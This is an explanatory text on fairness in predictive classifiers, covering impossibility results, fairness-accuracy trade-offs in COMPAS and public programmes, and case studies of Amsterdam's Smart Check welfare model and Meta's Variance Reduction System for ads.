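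The scores were also roughly calibrated. *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness* (Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues, 2017) reports that among defendants who scored 7, police rearrested 60 per cent of the white ones and 61 per cent of the Black ones. *ProPublica’s COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) reports that a mistake in how ProPublica built its dataset raised the overall rearrest rate from 36.2 to 45.1 per cent. The mistake had little effect on the false positive and false negative rates, so the disparity that ProPublica reported remains, but the figures in the table's first and last rows are too high.

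### Why the rates cannot all be equal

Both sides had counted correctly. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, explained the disagreement with an equation that links four rates:

- *p* is the base rate, the share of a group who are positive. Here that means rearrested.
- TPR, the true positive rate, is the share of positives whom the classifier flags.
- PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of flagged people who are positive. It equals 1 minus the false discovery rate.
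- FPR is the false positive rate, the share of negatives whom the classifier flags.

In a group of *n* people, *pn* are positive, and the classifier flags TPR × *pn* of them. For every true positive there are (1 − PPV)/PPV false positives, so the number of false positives is TPR × *pn* × (1 − PPV)/PPV. Dividing by the number of negatives, (1 − *p*)*n*, gives

FPR = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × TPR

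If two groups have the same positive predictive value (PPV) and the same true positive rate (TPR) but different base rates, their false positive rates must differ. Suppose PPV and TPR are both 0.6 in two groups of 1,000 people.

| | Base rate 0.3 | Base rate 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Positives | 300 | 500 |
| Correctly flagged | 180 | 300 |
| Wrongly flagged | 120 | 200 |
| Negatives | 700 | 500 |
| False positive rate | 17% | 40% |

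The group with the higher base rate has more false positives because it has more true positives. Since it also has fewer negatives, a larger share of them are wrongly classified as positive.

The equation also shows how much of the COMPAS gap comes from base rates. If white defendants had had the same PPV and TPR as Black defendants, their false positive rate would have been 27 per cent, compared with 45 per cent for Black defendants. Using the white defendants' values for both groups instead gives 23 per cent for white defendants and 38 per cent for Black defendants. Base rates therefore account for roughly 15 to 17 points of the 21-percentage-point gap. These base rates measure arrests, and the calculation doesn't explain why the police arrested one group more often.

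Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores before anyone applies a threshold. They considered three conditions: the scores are calibrated in each group, and the average score for positives and the average score for negatives are each the same in both groups.

A short argument shows why the conditions conflict. Call the average score of positives *x* and the average score of negatives *y*. In a calibrated group, the average score of all members equals the base rate, so

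*px* + (1 − *p*)*y* = *p*, or *y* = *p*(1 − *x* + *y*)

If two groups have different base rates but the same *x* and *y*, the equation can hold for both only if 1 − *x* + *y* = 0. Then *y* = 0 and *x* = 1, so every positive scores 1 and every negative scores 0.

All three conditions can therefore hold together only if prediction is perfect or base rates are equal. With equal base rates, a designer can meet them by giving everyone the same score, though that score would not distinguish between people. Kleinberg and colleagues also prove that coming close to meeting all three requires nearly perfect prediction or nearly equal base rates. These results apply to any method of assigning scores, including a judge's estimates.

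A designer can still equalise some of the rates by letting another differ. In the example with base rates of 0.3 and 0.5, a classifier might have a TPR of 0.6 and an FPR of 0.2 in both groups. But 56 per cent of the people flagged in the first group would be true positives, against 75 per cent in the second. An official who knew this would have a reason to take a flag more seriously in the second group, which is what calibration is meant to prevent.

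### Which rate matters

The best choice depends largely on what happens to people after the classifier flags them. Chouldechova considers a court that gives a longer sentence to everyone with a high score. Among people who would not reoffend, the average difference in sentence between two groups is then

(long sentence − short sentence) × difference in false positive rates

If a high score added ten months to a sentence, the COMPAS error rates would mean that Black defendants who would not reoffend received about two months more, on average, than white defendants who would not reoffend. Equal predictive value for the two groups would not remove this difference.

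When a classifier is used to decide who gets help, the people it misses lose out. Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani (2020) argue in *Empirical observation of negligible fairness-accuracy trade-offs in machine learning for public policy* that such programmes should compare true positive rates, so that people who need help have the same chance of getting it whatever their group. A welfare investigation is closer to a punishment, so it harms the people who are wrongly flagged.

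A lower false positive rate does not always mean that a group is better off. In the COMPAS data, 805 of 1,795 Black defendants who were not rearrested had high scores. If police began arresting 500 more Black people who posed little risk, and all of them got low scores, the rate would fall from 45 to 35 per cent. The same 805 people would still have high scores, and another 500 people would have been arrested. Because adding low-risk people to the denominator lowers the rate, Corbett-Davies and colleagues argue that it is a poor measure of a group's welfare. It is still informative about the burden on people already in the system, provided that the way people enter the system has not changed.

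### When equality makes both groups worse off

Any equality that the most accurate rule lacks requires giving up some accuracy, and the loss may fall on one group or on both. Liang, Lu and Mu (2022), in *Algorithm Design*, worked out when each happens. They describe an algorithm by two numbers, the average error in each group. One algorithm is better than another if it has lower errors in both groups and a smaller gap between them. The fairness-accuracy frontier is the set of possible pairs of group errors that no available algorithm can beat in this way. A designer may want the fewest errors overall, lower errors for the worse-served group, or equal errors. Each of these goals leads to a choice on the frontier, but the chosen points may differ.

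The earlier example of a classifier serving groups A and B had two rules. The table adds a third.

| | Error rate in group A | Error rate in group B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule 1 | 3% | 30% | 27 points |
| Rule 2 | 6% | 10% | 4 points |
| Rule 3 | 12% | 12% | None |

Rule 2 gives group B the fewest errors of the three, yet B still has more errors than A. Liang and colleagues call the inputs "group-skewed" when one group does worse even under the rule that suits it best. A designer then has to choose between equality and fewer errors for everyone. Rule 3 is on the frontier because it is the only one that removes the gap, although both groups would have fewer errors under Rule 2.

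Now suppose that Rule 2 had error rates of 12 per cent for A and 8 per cent for B. Each group would then have a lower error rate than the other under the rule that is best for it, which makes the inputs "group-balanced". Applying Rule 1 to a random 13 per cent of cases and the new Rule 2 to the rest would give both groups an error rate of about 10.8 per cent. Compared with Rule 1, this would raise group A's error rate and lower group B's. With group-balanced inputs, a designer never has a good reason to choose a rule that is worse for both groups than another available rule, however much they value equality.

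Inputs may be skewed when hospitals record the same information less accurately for poor patients than for rich ones. They may be balanced when the same fact has opposite meanings in the two groups, such as when frequent moves are a good sign about rich borrowers and a bad sign about poor ones. Liang and colleagues think it should be easy to check in data whether inputs are skewed or balanced, but they don't know which is more common.

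If the algorithm can use group membership, it can apply Rule 1 to group A and the original Rule 2 to group B, with error rates of 3 per cent for A and 10 per cent for B. Group B now has its lowest possible error rate. The only way to narrow the gap further is to make more mistakes about group A, which helps nobody. At that point it seems better to look for new data about group B than to insist on equality.

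### The estimated cost in Broward County

The best-known estimate of a large loss of accuracy comes from Corbett-Davies and colleagues. They used records of 3,377 Broward County defendants to train their own model to predict arrest for a violent crime within two years. They then imagined a court that detains the riskiest 30 per cent of defendants.

With one threshold for everyone, the court would detain 40 per cent of Black defendants and 18 per cent of white ones. Among those not arrested for violence, it would detain 32 per cent of Black defendants and 14 per cent of white ones. The researchers then added fairness constraints one at a time and looked for the safest rule that met each one while still detaining 30 per cent of defendants.

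| What must be equal across races | Detainees whom the single threshold would have released | Estimated rise in violent crime by released defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Share detained | 17% | 9% |
| False positive rate | 14% | 7% |
| Share detained among people with similar numbers of past convictions | 10% | 4% |

The number of detainees is fixed, so for each lower-risk person the court detains, it releases a higher-risk one. If the model's probabilities are right, the constraint is certain to cause some loss, because no constrained rule can do better than the best unconstrained rule on the measure the unconstrained rule optimises.

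The size of the effect is less certain. These figures are percentage increases in crime by released defendants, estimated from arrests, and they apply to exact equality. A court that allowed a gap of a few points would see a smaller increase. The calculation also counts only the immediate effects of detention. Cooper and Abrams object that detaining someone may make them more likely to be arrested later, in which case detaining fewer people from one group could have benefits that the estimate omits.

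### Four programmes where the cost was tiny

Rodolfa and colleagues had worked with public agencies on systems that choose people or places for limited help, and expected to find a similar trade-off. They studied four cases:

- Johnson County, Kansas, wanted to offer mental health support to 500 people at risk of returning to jail.
- San Jose, California, could not inspect all its 4,500 apartment buildings and similar properties every year, and wanted to find serious safety violations.
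- El Salvador's education ministry wanted to help the 10,000 students in one region who were most likely to drop out.
- The crowdfunding site DonorsChoose had published data on teachers' requests for money. The researchers imagined a programme that would help 1,000 requests at risk of failing.

In each case they trained models on past data and chose a separate threshold for each group so that the true positive rates would match. They then tested the thresholds on later data, as an agency would have to do.

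Before correction, the true positive rate in Kansas was about 50 per cent higher for white people than for others, and the largest disparity among the students was 250 per cent. The correction greatly reduced these gaps, yet precision, the share of selected cases that needed help, never changed by more than one percentage point. Across all the models the researchers tried for one period in Kansas, precision fell by an average of 0.06 points.

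Suppose, with invented numbers, that the Kansas programme replaces 50 white people just above its cutoff with 50 Black people just below theirs. If half of the first group and 48 per cent of the second would return to jail without help, the list loses one correct choice out of 500. The loss in accuracy is small because both cutoffs fall among people who are likely to need help.

Rodolfa and colleagues suggest that this happens mainly when a programme can help only a few people. The Salvadoran list covered about 3 per cent of students, whereas the imaginary court detained 30 per cent of defendants. Selecting people further down a ranking may require larger changes to the thresholds, and equal treatment may also reduce accuracy more when a model predicts much less well for one group. The Broward County study also imposed different kinds of equality. The two sets of results are therefore compatible,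 but the loss of accuracy in any other system would have to be measured separately. Four projects from one research group are too few to show that the loss is usually negligible, but they do show that it need not be large.

### Equally accurate models

A designer may be able to equalise error rates between groups without losing accuracy if other models are as accurate as the current one. Suppose two models are tested on the same 1,000 people, 500 from each of two groups, and each makes 100 errors. The first model makes 30 errors in the first group and 70 in the second, while the second model makes 50 in each. Switching to the second model closes the gap without reducing overall accuracy, though it makes 20 more errors in the first group.

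*The Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoff Myth in AI* (Cofone, 2025) draws on work by Emily Black and others, who found that a given problem nearly always has many equally accurate models. The least discriminatory of them may be hard to find, but engineers can usually find one that discriminates less than their first attempt. Cofone, a law professor, thinks this undermines the excuse that a less discriminatory model would have been less accurate.

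It is therefore worth searching for an equally accurate model with less disparity, but the search may not reduce the disparity enough. Rodolfa and colleagues tried a large range of models in Kansas, and every uncorrected one had a substantial disparity. They needed separate thresholds for each group to remove it. Chouldechova's equation also applies whichever model is chosen. If base rates differ between groups, equally accurate models may distribute their errors differently, but no imperfect model can have equal predictive values, true positive rates and false positive rates across the groups.

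Requiring equal error rates can reduce accuracy. Rule 3 in the table above has equal error rates because it makes more mistakes than Rule 2 in both groups. This is a counterexample to Cofone's further argument that equality of error rates cannot conflict with accuracy because it is a requirement about accuracy.

### Accuracy according to biased records

A more serious objection is that the accuracy figures in these comparisons may be wrong. Suppose two groups have 1,000 people each, and 500 people in each group commit another crime, but police arrest all 500 in the first group and only 300 in the second. The recorded base rates are then 50 and 30 per cent, as in the example for Chouldechova's equation, although the true rate is 50 per cent in both groups.

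A classifier that identified every reoffender would flag 500 people in each group. Measured against the arrest records, it would appear right about everyone in the first group but only 80 per cent of the second, because 200 of its correct predictions would appear as false positives. A classifier that reproduced the records would appear perfectly accurate. An engineer comparing the two would conclude that flagging both groups equally lowers overall accuracy by ten points, even though it corrects 200 mistakes in the records.

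Cooper and Abrams argue that much of the research on trade-offs makes this mistake. Researchers acknowledge that past discrimination has affected the labels, then measure accuracy as if the labels were true. They also object to the phrase "cost of fairness", because it implies that fairness, unlike accuracy, needs a justification. One could just as reasonably speak of the cost of accuracy. They are wary of the common proposal to collect more information about disadvantaged groups, since that can mean more surveillance of people the authorities already watch closely.

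Favier, Calders and colleagues (2024) formalise the objection about labels in *How to be fair?*. They imagine a fair world that nobody can observe, and a process that distorts it to produce the available data. The process may change some people's labels or leave some people out. They judge a correction by how accurate the resulting model would be in the fair world. Earlier experiments with artificial data had found that a fairness constraint sometimes improved accuracy on undistorted data, and Favier and colleagues set out to explain when this can happen. They also found that minimising a measure of unfairness does not always lead to the fairest result. In the arrest example, equal flagging rates would help only if the classifier flagged the 200 reoffenders whom the police had missed, rather than 200 innocent people.

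It is hard to know how wrong the labels are. Cofone cites estimates of the racial gap in the probability of arrest that range from 9 per cent to more than double, so an analyst's results could vary greatly with the estimate chosen. Corbett-Davies and Goel argue that arrests for violent crime may be more reliable than other arrests, but Cofone thinks they are biased too. The objection is much weaker for a disease such as diabetes, which doctors can confirm with a blood test, and there equal screening rates do reduce accuracy. Calling the trade-off a myth therefore goes too far, but a designer who claims that equality reduces accuracy should first show that the labels are sound.

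### Correcting before, during or after training

Designers who decide to correct a disparity can do it at three stages.

| Stage | What designers change | Main advantage | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | The data, for example by resampling cases or changing labels | Works with many kinds of model | May discard useful information |
| During training | The loss, for example by adding a penalty for unequal error rates | Can balance both aims as the model learns | Requires a new model for each change of policy |
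| After training | The threshold for each group | Simple to adjust and to inspect | Officials must know each person's group and openly treat equal scores differently |

In theory, equalising rates across groups often requires only a change of thresholds. Corbett-Davies and colleagues proved that, if the risk estimates are accurate, the safest rule that equalises detention rates or false positive rates sets a separate threshold for each group. More elaborate training could not improve on this rule unless it produced better risk estimates.

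In the public programmes, Rodolfa and colleagues compared setting separate thresholds on a single model with selecting the best model for each group. Selecting a model for each group was no more accurate, and in Kansas it was worse at removing the disparity between white and Hispanic people. This was apparently because Hispanic people made up only about 11 per cent of the data and the model chosen for them fitted chance patterns. The method became competitive when the researchers resampled the data to raise the Hispanic share above 20 per cent. Some methods that change how a model is trained were equivalent to separate thresholds under certain conditions, and others didn't suit programmes that select a fixed number of people.

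Like a new training objective, separate thresholds can't make up for biased labels or uninformative features.

### Learning and choosing

An experiment on medical images suggests another reason to keep policy goals out of training. Missing a case of pneumonia is much worse than raising a false alarm, so engineers often give pneumonia cases more weight in the loss. Four economists tested whether this helps. Autor, Caplin and colleagues (2025), in *Misaligned by Design*, trained a neural network on chest X-rays with pneumonia weighted 99 to 1 against other conditions. They also trained it with the ordinary, unweighted loss and then adjusted its predictions with the formula

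adjusted prediction = 99*q* / (99*q* + 1 − *q*)

where *q* is the network's estimate of the chance of pneumonia. They judged both versions by the weighted loss, for which only the first had been trained. The second did better, with an average loss of 0.749 compared with 0.805, and it was ahead in every run and at every stage of training.

The economists explain this by separating a classifier's two tasks, learning from an X-ray how likely pneumonia is and choosing an answer based on that likelihood. The weights lead to the right choice but can reduce how much training rewards learning. The table applies the formula to four patients.

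| Chance of pneumonia, given what the network has learned | Best prediction under the 99 to 1 weighting |
|---|---|
| 1% | 50% |
| 10% | 92% |
| 50% | 99% |
| 90% | 99.9% |

With the weighted loss, learning to distinguish the third patient from the fourth changes the best prediction by less than one percentage point. The loss falls only slightly, so training does little to teach the network the difference. With the ordinary loss, the prediction would move from 50 to 90 per cent, and the loss would fall much more. The designer can therefore train with the ordinary loss and apply the weights afterwards.

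Adjusting afterwards also reduced the weighted loss for three other chest conditions and in two tests on everyday images. The reductions ranged from 1.4 per cent for one lung condition to 27 per cent for pictures of cats. But a lower loss did not always lead to better decisions, and for two of the chest conditions the average quality of the final classifications was the same to three decimal places. Without the adjustment, the ordinary network did much worse on the weighted measure than the network trained with weights. Autor and colleagues also note that weighting strengthens the incentive to learn at extreme probabilities, so it might work better on some problems.

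Their experiment concerned how serious different errors are, not how different groups are treated, and they leave fairness to future work. They see a resemblance to fairness research that favours training a model without constraints and adjusting its decisions later. But their explanation doesn't apply directly to a designer who gives more weight to a small group. If the loss counts ten times as much for every member of that group, whether or not they have pneumonia, the best prediction for each person is still the true probability. The weights then increase the group's influence on training without pushing all the predictions in one direction.

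## Two corrected systems: Amsterdam's welfare check and Meta's ad delivery

Independent evaluations of public-sector AI in use are still rare, according to *Applied and Filtered* (2026), an audit of a public employment service. Evidence from before and after an attempted repair seems to be rarer still, but two cases come close to providing it. Amsterdam reweighted its welfare classifier's training records, then tried the new version on real applicants. Meta kept using predicted engagement to deliver ads but added a fairness constraint, because a legal settlement required one for housing ads.

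### Amsterdam's first model

Amsterdam began designing its classifier, Smart Check, in 2019, when welfare software already had a bad reputation in the Netherlands. The national government had used an algorithm to build risk profiles of parents who received childcare benefits. Over six years, officials wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of fraud, most of them migrants or the children of migrants, and the government resigned over the scandal in 2021. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) describes how the city tried to build a fairer system.

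The city wanted to investigate fewer applicants and to reject a higher share of those it investigated. It also wanted to avoid bias against vulnerable groups and to outperform its caseworkers. By the city's figures, more than half of its investigations of applications found nothing wrong. Officials projected that the model would save €2.4 million a year and prevent up to 125 residents from facing debt collection.

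Smart Check was an "explainable boosting machine", a type of model whose predictions are easier to trace than those of most models. Its 15 features included an applicant's assets, earlier benefits and number of registered addresses. Its training label, "investigation worthy", came from 3,400 past investigations, and the city admitted that staff had interpreted the term subjectively.

The software only gave advice. According to the Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness*, the system's official public entry, one enforcement officer would check each flag, a second would investigate if necessary, and an employee from another department would decide on the application. The city also consulted its Participation Council, a committee of welfare recipients and their advocates. Designers dropped several variables, including age, after the council objected to them. But in March 2022 the council called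 for the whole project to stop because it considered the checks disproportionate when only about 3 per cent of applications were fraudulent.

The city tested the first model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Staff then reinvestigated the flagged cases, with no consequences for the applicants. The table shows three of the rates Lighthouse Reports calculated for this model.

| | Non-Dutch applicants | Dutch applicants | How much higher for non-Dutch |
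|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 53.04% | 34.58% | 53% |
| Wrongly flagged, among those who did not need investigating (false positive rate) | 43.88% | 25.86% | 70% |
| Wrongly flagged, among the whole group | 17.68% | 13.70% | 29% |

The city chose to equalise the rate in the last row, which Lighthouse Reports calls the false positive share. Officials wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly, and they thought the false discovery rate had more to do with efficiency. That is a reasonable aim, but the measure has a weakness:

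false positive share = false positive rate × share of the group who do not need investigating

By the city's labels, about 40 per cent of the non-Dutch applicants and 53 per cent of the Dutch ones did not need investigating. If the false positive share had been 15 per cent in both groups, the false positive rate would still have been 37 per cent for non-Dutch applicants and 28 per cent for Dutch ones. Non-Dutch applicants who did not need investigating would therefore have remained more likely to face an investigation than Dutch applicants who did not need it. The reliability of the measure also depends on the reliability of the staff's labels.

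Even by the city's measure, the model was almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one, and 14 per cent more likely to wrongly flag men than women. The city also checked its caseworkers for bias, which public bodies rarely do before introducing such a system. The caseworkers were biased in the opposite direction, wrongly flagging women and Dutch nationals more often. Overall, though, Lighthouse Reports found that the model was more biased against vulnerable groups than the caseworkers were.

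### Reweighting the past cases

The city tried to correct the bias by reweighting the training data, which means multiplying the loss on each past case by a number so that some cases count for more. It gave extra weight to people with a Western nationality whose applications had warranted investigation and to people with a non-Western nationality whose applications had not. It gave less weight to the other two combinations.

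In an invented example with 100 people in each group, the weights could look like this:

| | Cases | Weight | Weighted cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Western, needed investigating | 40 | 1.25 | 50 |
| Western, did not | 60 | 0.83 | 50 |
| Non-Western, needed investigating | 60 | 0.83 | 50 |
| Non-Western, did not | 40 | 1.25 | 50 |

In the weighted data, half of each group needed investigating, so a feature that only revealed someone's nationality would no longer help the model predict the label.

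Whether this makes the model more accurate depends on why the original figures differed. If caseworkers had been harsher on non-Western applicants, the weights would partly correct for that bias. If those applicants really had made more serious mistakes, the weights would make the model underestimate their risk. The city had no independent check of the labels, so it could not tell which was true.

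On the test data, reweighting gave Western and non-Western applicants almost the same false positive share, as the city had wanted. The Pulitzer Center reports that the model was also 20 per cent more accurate than caseworkers in internal tests. But the bias against men, which the city had not tried to correct, remained. Full-time parents already had a higher false positive rate than other applicants, and reweighting widened the gap. The city's analysts had not looked at whether applicants had children.

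The gap in false discovery rates between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants also grew. When base rates differ, an imperfect classifier cannot equalise every rate, but it can sometimes narrow one gap without widening another. Lighthouse Reports therefore goes too far in describing this kind of trade-off as mathematically guaranteed.

Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, had warned that equal results for migrants as a whole could hide unequal results for migrant women, or for migrant women in certain postcodes. Testing every combination would soon leave too few people in each group to measure anything.

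### The pilot on real applicants

In a 2023 pilot, Smart Check screened nearly 1,600 real applications, and this time a flag could lead to an investigation. The pilot ran from April to July according to the Algorithm Register, but from June to August according to Lighthouse Reports.

The bias had changed direction, and women were now 22 per cent more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch nationals more likely than foreigners. The model also led to more investigations, although it was meant to reduce them, and it was barely better than caseworkers at finding applications that deserved one. In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge of social affairs, stopped the project, and the city council agreed the following April.

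The city's account is more favourable to the model. According to openresearch.amsterdam, the city's research platform, the final evaluation found that Smart Check appeared to work better than the old method and produced fewer false positives, but that the analysis of bias was inconclusive. The published accounts don't resolve this disagreement. Privacy law prevented the city from sharing individual records, so Lighthouse Reports relied on totals that the city calculated for it. The city also could not exactly reproduce some of its own earlier results.

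The extra investigations have a likely explanation. Cases that needed investigating were far more common in the training data than in ordinary screening. Suppose that exactly half of the training cases and 7 per cent of real applications needed investigating, and that cases with the same label looked alike in both. In the training data, the threshold score of 0.56 would mean odds of 0.56 to 0.44, or about 1.27 to 1. For real applications, the starting odds would be 7 to 93 instead of 1 to 1, so the same score would mean odds of

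1.27 × 7/93 ≈ 0.096 to 1

That is a risk of only about 9 per cent. To flag people at a real risk of 56 per cent, the city would have needed a threshold of about 0.94. Lighthouse Reports agrees that the threshold was probably too low and that raising it would have been easy.

The reversal of the bias is much harder to explain. A threshold that is too low for everyone does not obviously explain why Dutch applicants did worse than foreigners, when they had done better before reweighting and about equally well after it. The people who applied in 2023 may have differed from earlier applicants. Staff, who decided whether a flag had been wrong, may also have judged cases differently once their decisions had consequences.

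Chance could also be part of the explanation. Suppose half of the 1,600 applicants were men and half were women, and the model wrongly flagged 80 men and 98 women. The rate for women would be about 22 per cent higher, but a gap at least that large would arise by chance about one time in seven. If the model had wrongly flagged 160 men and 195 women, a gap at least that large would arise by chance only about one time in 30. Without the actual counts, a reader can't tell whether the pilot revealed a new bias or mostly noise.

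De Koning, the pilot's manager, wanted about 12 more months to test and refine the model. Instead, the city went back to its caseworkers, whom its own analysis had found biased against women and Dutch nationals. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, told reporters this was "a bit like no decision". The city promised a report on human bias in the welfare process but has postponed it several times, according to the Pulitzer Center. The city estimated that the project cost about €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consulting firm Deloitte.

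The pilot fits the prediction that a corrected classifier will do worse in use than on old records. It is weaker evidence about whether the objective was wrong, because the city never tried a better label. Getting one by independently reviewing a random sample would have cost money and put some honest people through extra checks.

### How predicted clicks decide who sees a job ad

Amsterdam's problem may have begun with biased records. In advertising, unequal treatment can arise even when every prediction is correct. Each time Facebook has space for an ad, it holds an auction among the ads aimed at that user. The winner is the ad with the highest total value:

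total value = bid × estimated action rate + quality score

The estimated action rate is the predicted chance that the user will do what the advertiser wants, such as clicking. Advertisers usually set only a budget, and Meta's software bids for them.

Suppose that a job ad has a bid of 100 and a quality score of 1, and the model correctly predicts that 3 per cent of men and 2 per cent of women would click on it. The ad is worth 4 when the user is a man and 3 when the user is a woman. If the best rival ad is worth 3.5 for everyone, all the men see the job ad and none of the women do. A real difference in interest of one percentage point therefore leads the auction to exclude every woman, including the 2 per cent who would have clicked.

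In *Discrimination through Optimization* (2019), Muhammad Ali, Piotr Sapiezynski and colleagues designed paired ads to separate Facebook's influence on who saw an ad from the advertiser's choice of audience. They found that Facebook's delivery was skewed by gender and race even when the advertiser's targeting was neutral. Later audits found similar skews in ads for jobs and education.

### The settlement and the Variance Reduction System

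In June 2022 the US Justice Department sued Meta, alleging that its delivery of housing ads discriminated by race, sex and other protected characteristics, and announced a settlement the same day. Meta paid a civil penalty of $115,054, the legal maximum. It also stopped using an audience-selection tool called Special Ad Audience for housing ads and agreed to build a system later named the Variance Reduction System (VRS).

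VRS compares two sets of figures for each ad. The delivery ratio is a group's share of the ad's impressions, meaning the number of times the ad appears on someone's screen. The eligible ratio is the group's share of all the ad impressions, from any advertiser, that the ad's potential audience received in the previous 30 days. The variance is half the sum of the differences:

variance = ½ × Σ |eligible ratio − delivery ratio|

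If men and women each have an eligible ratio of 50 per cent but men get 40 per cent of an ad's impressions, the variance is ½ × (10 + 10) = 10 per cent. Moving a tenth of all impressions from women to men would reduce the variance to zero.

Meta and the Justice Department agreed on the minimum share of housing ads whose variance must be within each limit, so the settlement allows some ads to miss the target.

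| Size of ad | Limit on variance | Minimum share of ads, by gender | Minimum share of ads, by estimated race |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 1,000 impressions | 10% | 91.7% | 81.0% |
| At least 1,000 impressions | 5% | 84.5% | 61.0% |
| At least 300 impressions | 10% | 90.2% | 80.1% |
| At least 300 impressions | 5% | 78.3% | 56.8% |

Meta knows users' gender from their profiles and estimates race from surnames and postcodes. While an ad is running, VRS repeatedly measures the ad's variance and changes the bids to bring the delivery ratios closer to the eligible ratios. The part of the system that chooses each change receives the latest variance and a numerical summary of the user, but not the user's race or gender.

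In the job ad example, multiplying the bid by 1.3 for women would raise the ad's value from 3 to 3.6, enough to beat the rival ad. Multiplying the bid by 0.8 for men would lower its value from 4 to 3.4, so men would stop seeing it. Both changes reduce the variance, but only the first increases the number of people who learn about the job.

### What the settlement left out

In *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025) identify three gaps in the settlement. The most basic is that the settlement counts impressions instead of people. If Facebook showed an ad once to each of 100 men and 100 times to one woman, each sex would get half the impressions. If the eligible audience were also half men and half women, the variance would be zero.

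The settlement also allows Meta to miss the target on its largest ads, because an ad with a thousand impressions counts as much towards the required share as one with a million. The 10 per cent limit for race permits Meta to leave out 19 per cent of ads. Imana and colleagues estimated the possible effect using public data on about 33,000 political ads, with 1.3 billion impressions in total. The largest 19 per cent of those ads accounted for 79 per cent of the impressions. The estimate assumes that housing ads vary in size much as political ads do, and it isn't evidence that Meta has exploited this rule.

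The last gap is that Meta can comply by showing an ad to fewer people in the favoured group without showing it to more people in the other, as in the job example. Researchers call this levelling down.

In *Addressing Discrimination in Social Media Ad Delivery*, a guide based on the same research, Ebadolahi (2025) adds that a fairness target should not depend on past ad delivery. The eligible ratio does depend on it, so if women in the potential audience received fewer ads than men last month, VRS will aim to give them fewer impressions of the current ad.

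An outside firm, Guidehouse, checks whether Meta complies. Meta proposed the firm and pays it, with the Justice Department's consent. Guidehouse recalculates the variance from totals that Meta supplies. It runs no test ads and receives no information about what advertisers pay, so it could not have noticed most of what Imana and colleagues later found.

### Testing VRS with real ads

The researchers bought each of six ads twice, once with VRS and once without. They turned VRS on by declaring the ad to be about housing. None of the ads was actually for housing, because Facebook might have rejected a housing ad that wasn't declared as one. Two were for products with stereotyped audiences, a hair product associated with Black women and golf, which is associated with white men. The other four were for universities, insurance and financial services.

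Each ad ran for 24 hours on a budget of $20. The researchers drew its audience from North Carolina's voter records, in lists of 30,000 people with equal numbers of Black women, Black men, white women and white men. They repeated the experiment with three audiences and tested race and gender separately, for a total of 36 pairs.

VRS reduced the variance by race from above 10 per cent in all 18 comparisons to below 10 per cent in all 18, and to below 5 per cent in 15 of them. The variance by gender had less room to fall, because it was already below 5 per cent in 15 of 18 comparisons without VRS.

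These figures somewhat overstate how well VRS worked. Outsiders can't see the eligible ratios, so the researchers estimated them by averaging the results of the ads that used VRS, which meant those ads were bound to look fairly close to the target. But if VRS had done nothing, the hair product ad and the golf ad would still have reached very different audiences. Instead, the racial mix was similar whatever the ad was for, which is good evidence that the system worked as a constraint.

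VRS did less well at giving people access to opportunities. On average, it reduced the number of people an ad reached by 9.8 per cent and raised the cost of reaching 1,000 people by 12 per cent. The two versions of each ad had to run on separate audiences so that they would not bid against each other, and competition with other advertisers could explain some of the difference in any single pair. It is unlikely to explain the overall pattern, because the test was repeated across 36 pairs.

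Imana and colleagues counted how many people in each group the hair product ad reached. In four of six comparisons, VRS reduced the number in both groups, so neither gained from the narrower gap. In a fifth, the number fell a lot in one group without a matching rise in the other. This is only one ad, and white men may not have missed much by seeing it less often. With an ad for a flat or a job, the same result would mean fewer people in every group heard about it.

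Meta had voluntarily extended VRS to ads for jobs and credit, for which the settlement sets no targets. The researchers tested this by running the hair-product ad under each declaration.

| How the researchers declared the ad | Share of impressions that went to Black users |
|---|---|
| Housing | 43–44% |
| Employment or credit | 55–60% |
| None of these (no VRS) | 60–65% |

The voluntary version had little effect. The researchers tested only one ad, on three audiences, but the difference is large and consistent.

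### Splitting the budget

Imana and colleagues used a much simpler method to test whether fairer ad delivery has to reduce access. They split the $20 into four $5 campaigns, one each for Black women, Black men, white women and white men. They compared the combined results with those of a single $20 campaign that used VRS, again in 36 pairs.

In the great majority of comparisons, splitting the budget reached more Black people, white people, women and men than VRS did, and so cost advertisers less per person. It probably works because the money reserved for women can't be spent showing the ad to men. With that money, Facebook uses its predictions only to choose which women see the ad.

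Equal budgets don't guarantee equal numbers of impressions, since one group may cost more to reach than another. The method would also become unwieldy with many overlapping groups. Housing advertisers could not easily adopt it themselves, because the settlement forbids Meta to offer them targeting options based on protected characteristics. Meta would have to split the budget for them, using the same estimates of race that VRS already needs. The researchers don't consider budget-splitting a finished solution, but it shows that at least part of the extra cost came from how Meta built VRS and was avoidable.

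### Job ads in the Netherlands and France

European regulators have examined Facebook's job ads under laws against indirect discrimination, which means practices that look neutral but disadvantage one group. The campaign group Global Witness had run ads for real vacancies, with gender-neutral wording and pictures, and found that Facebook showed them selectively by gender.

In February 2025 the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights ruled that Meta's Irish subsidiary was indirectly discriminating by gender when it showed job ads to Dutch users. According to Prakken d'Oliveira, the law firm that represented the complainants, the institute found that the research created a presumption of discrimination, which Meta had failed to rebut. It also said that Meta had a duty to monitor its algorithm for stereotyping and counteract any it found.

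France's rights watchdog, the Défenseur des Droits, reached a similar conclusion on 10 October 2025, in a case that Global Witness brought with two women's organisations. Facebook had shown job ads for mechanics almost exclusively to men and those for preschool teachers mainly to women, according to Kumararajah's *Facebook’s job ads ruling opens a new era of accountability*. The watchdog gave Meta three months to outline corrective measures. Meta rejected the ruling in November (Reuters, *Meta rejects French rights watchdog's ruling against algorithm*).

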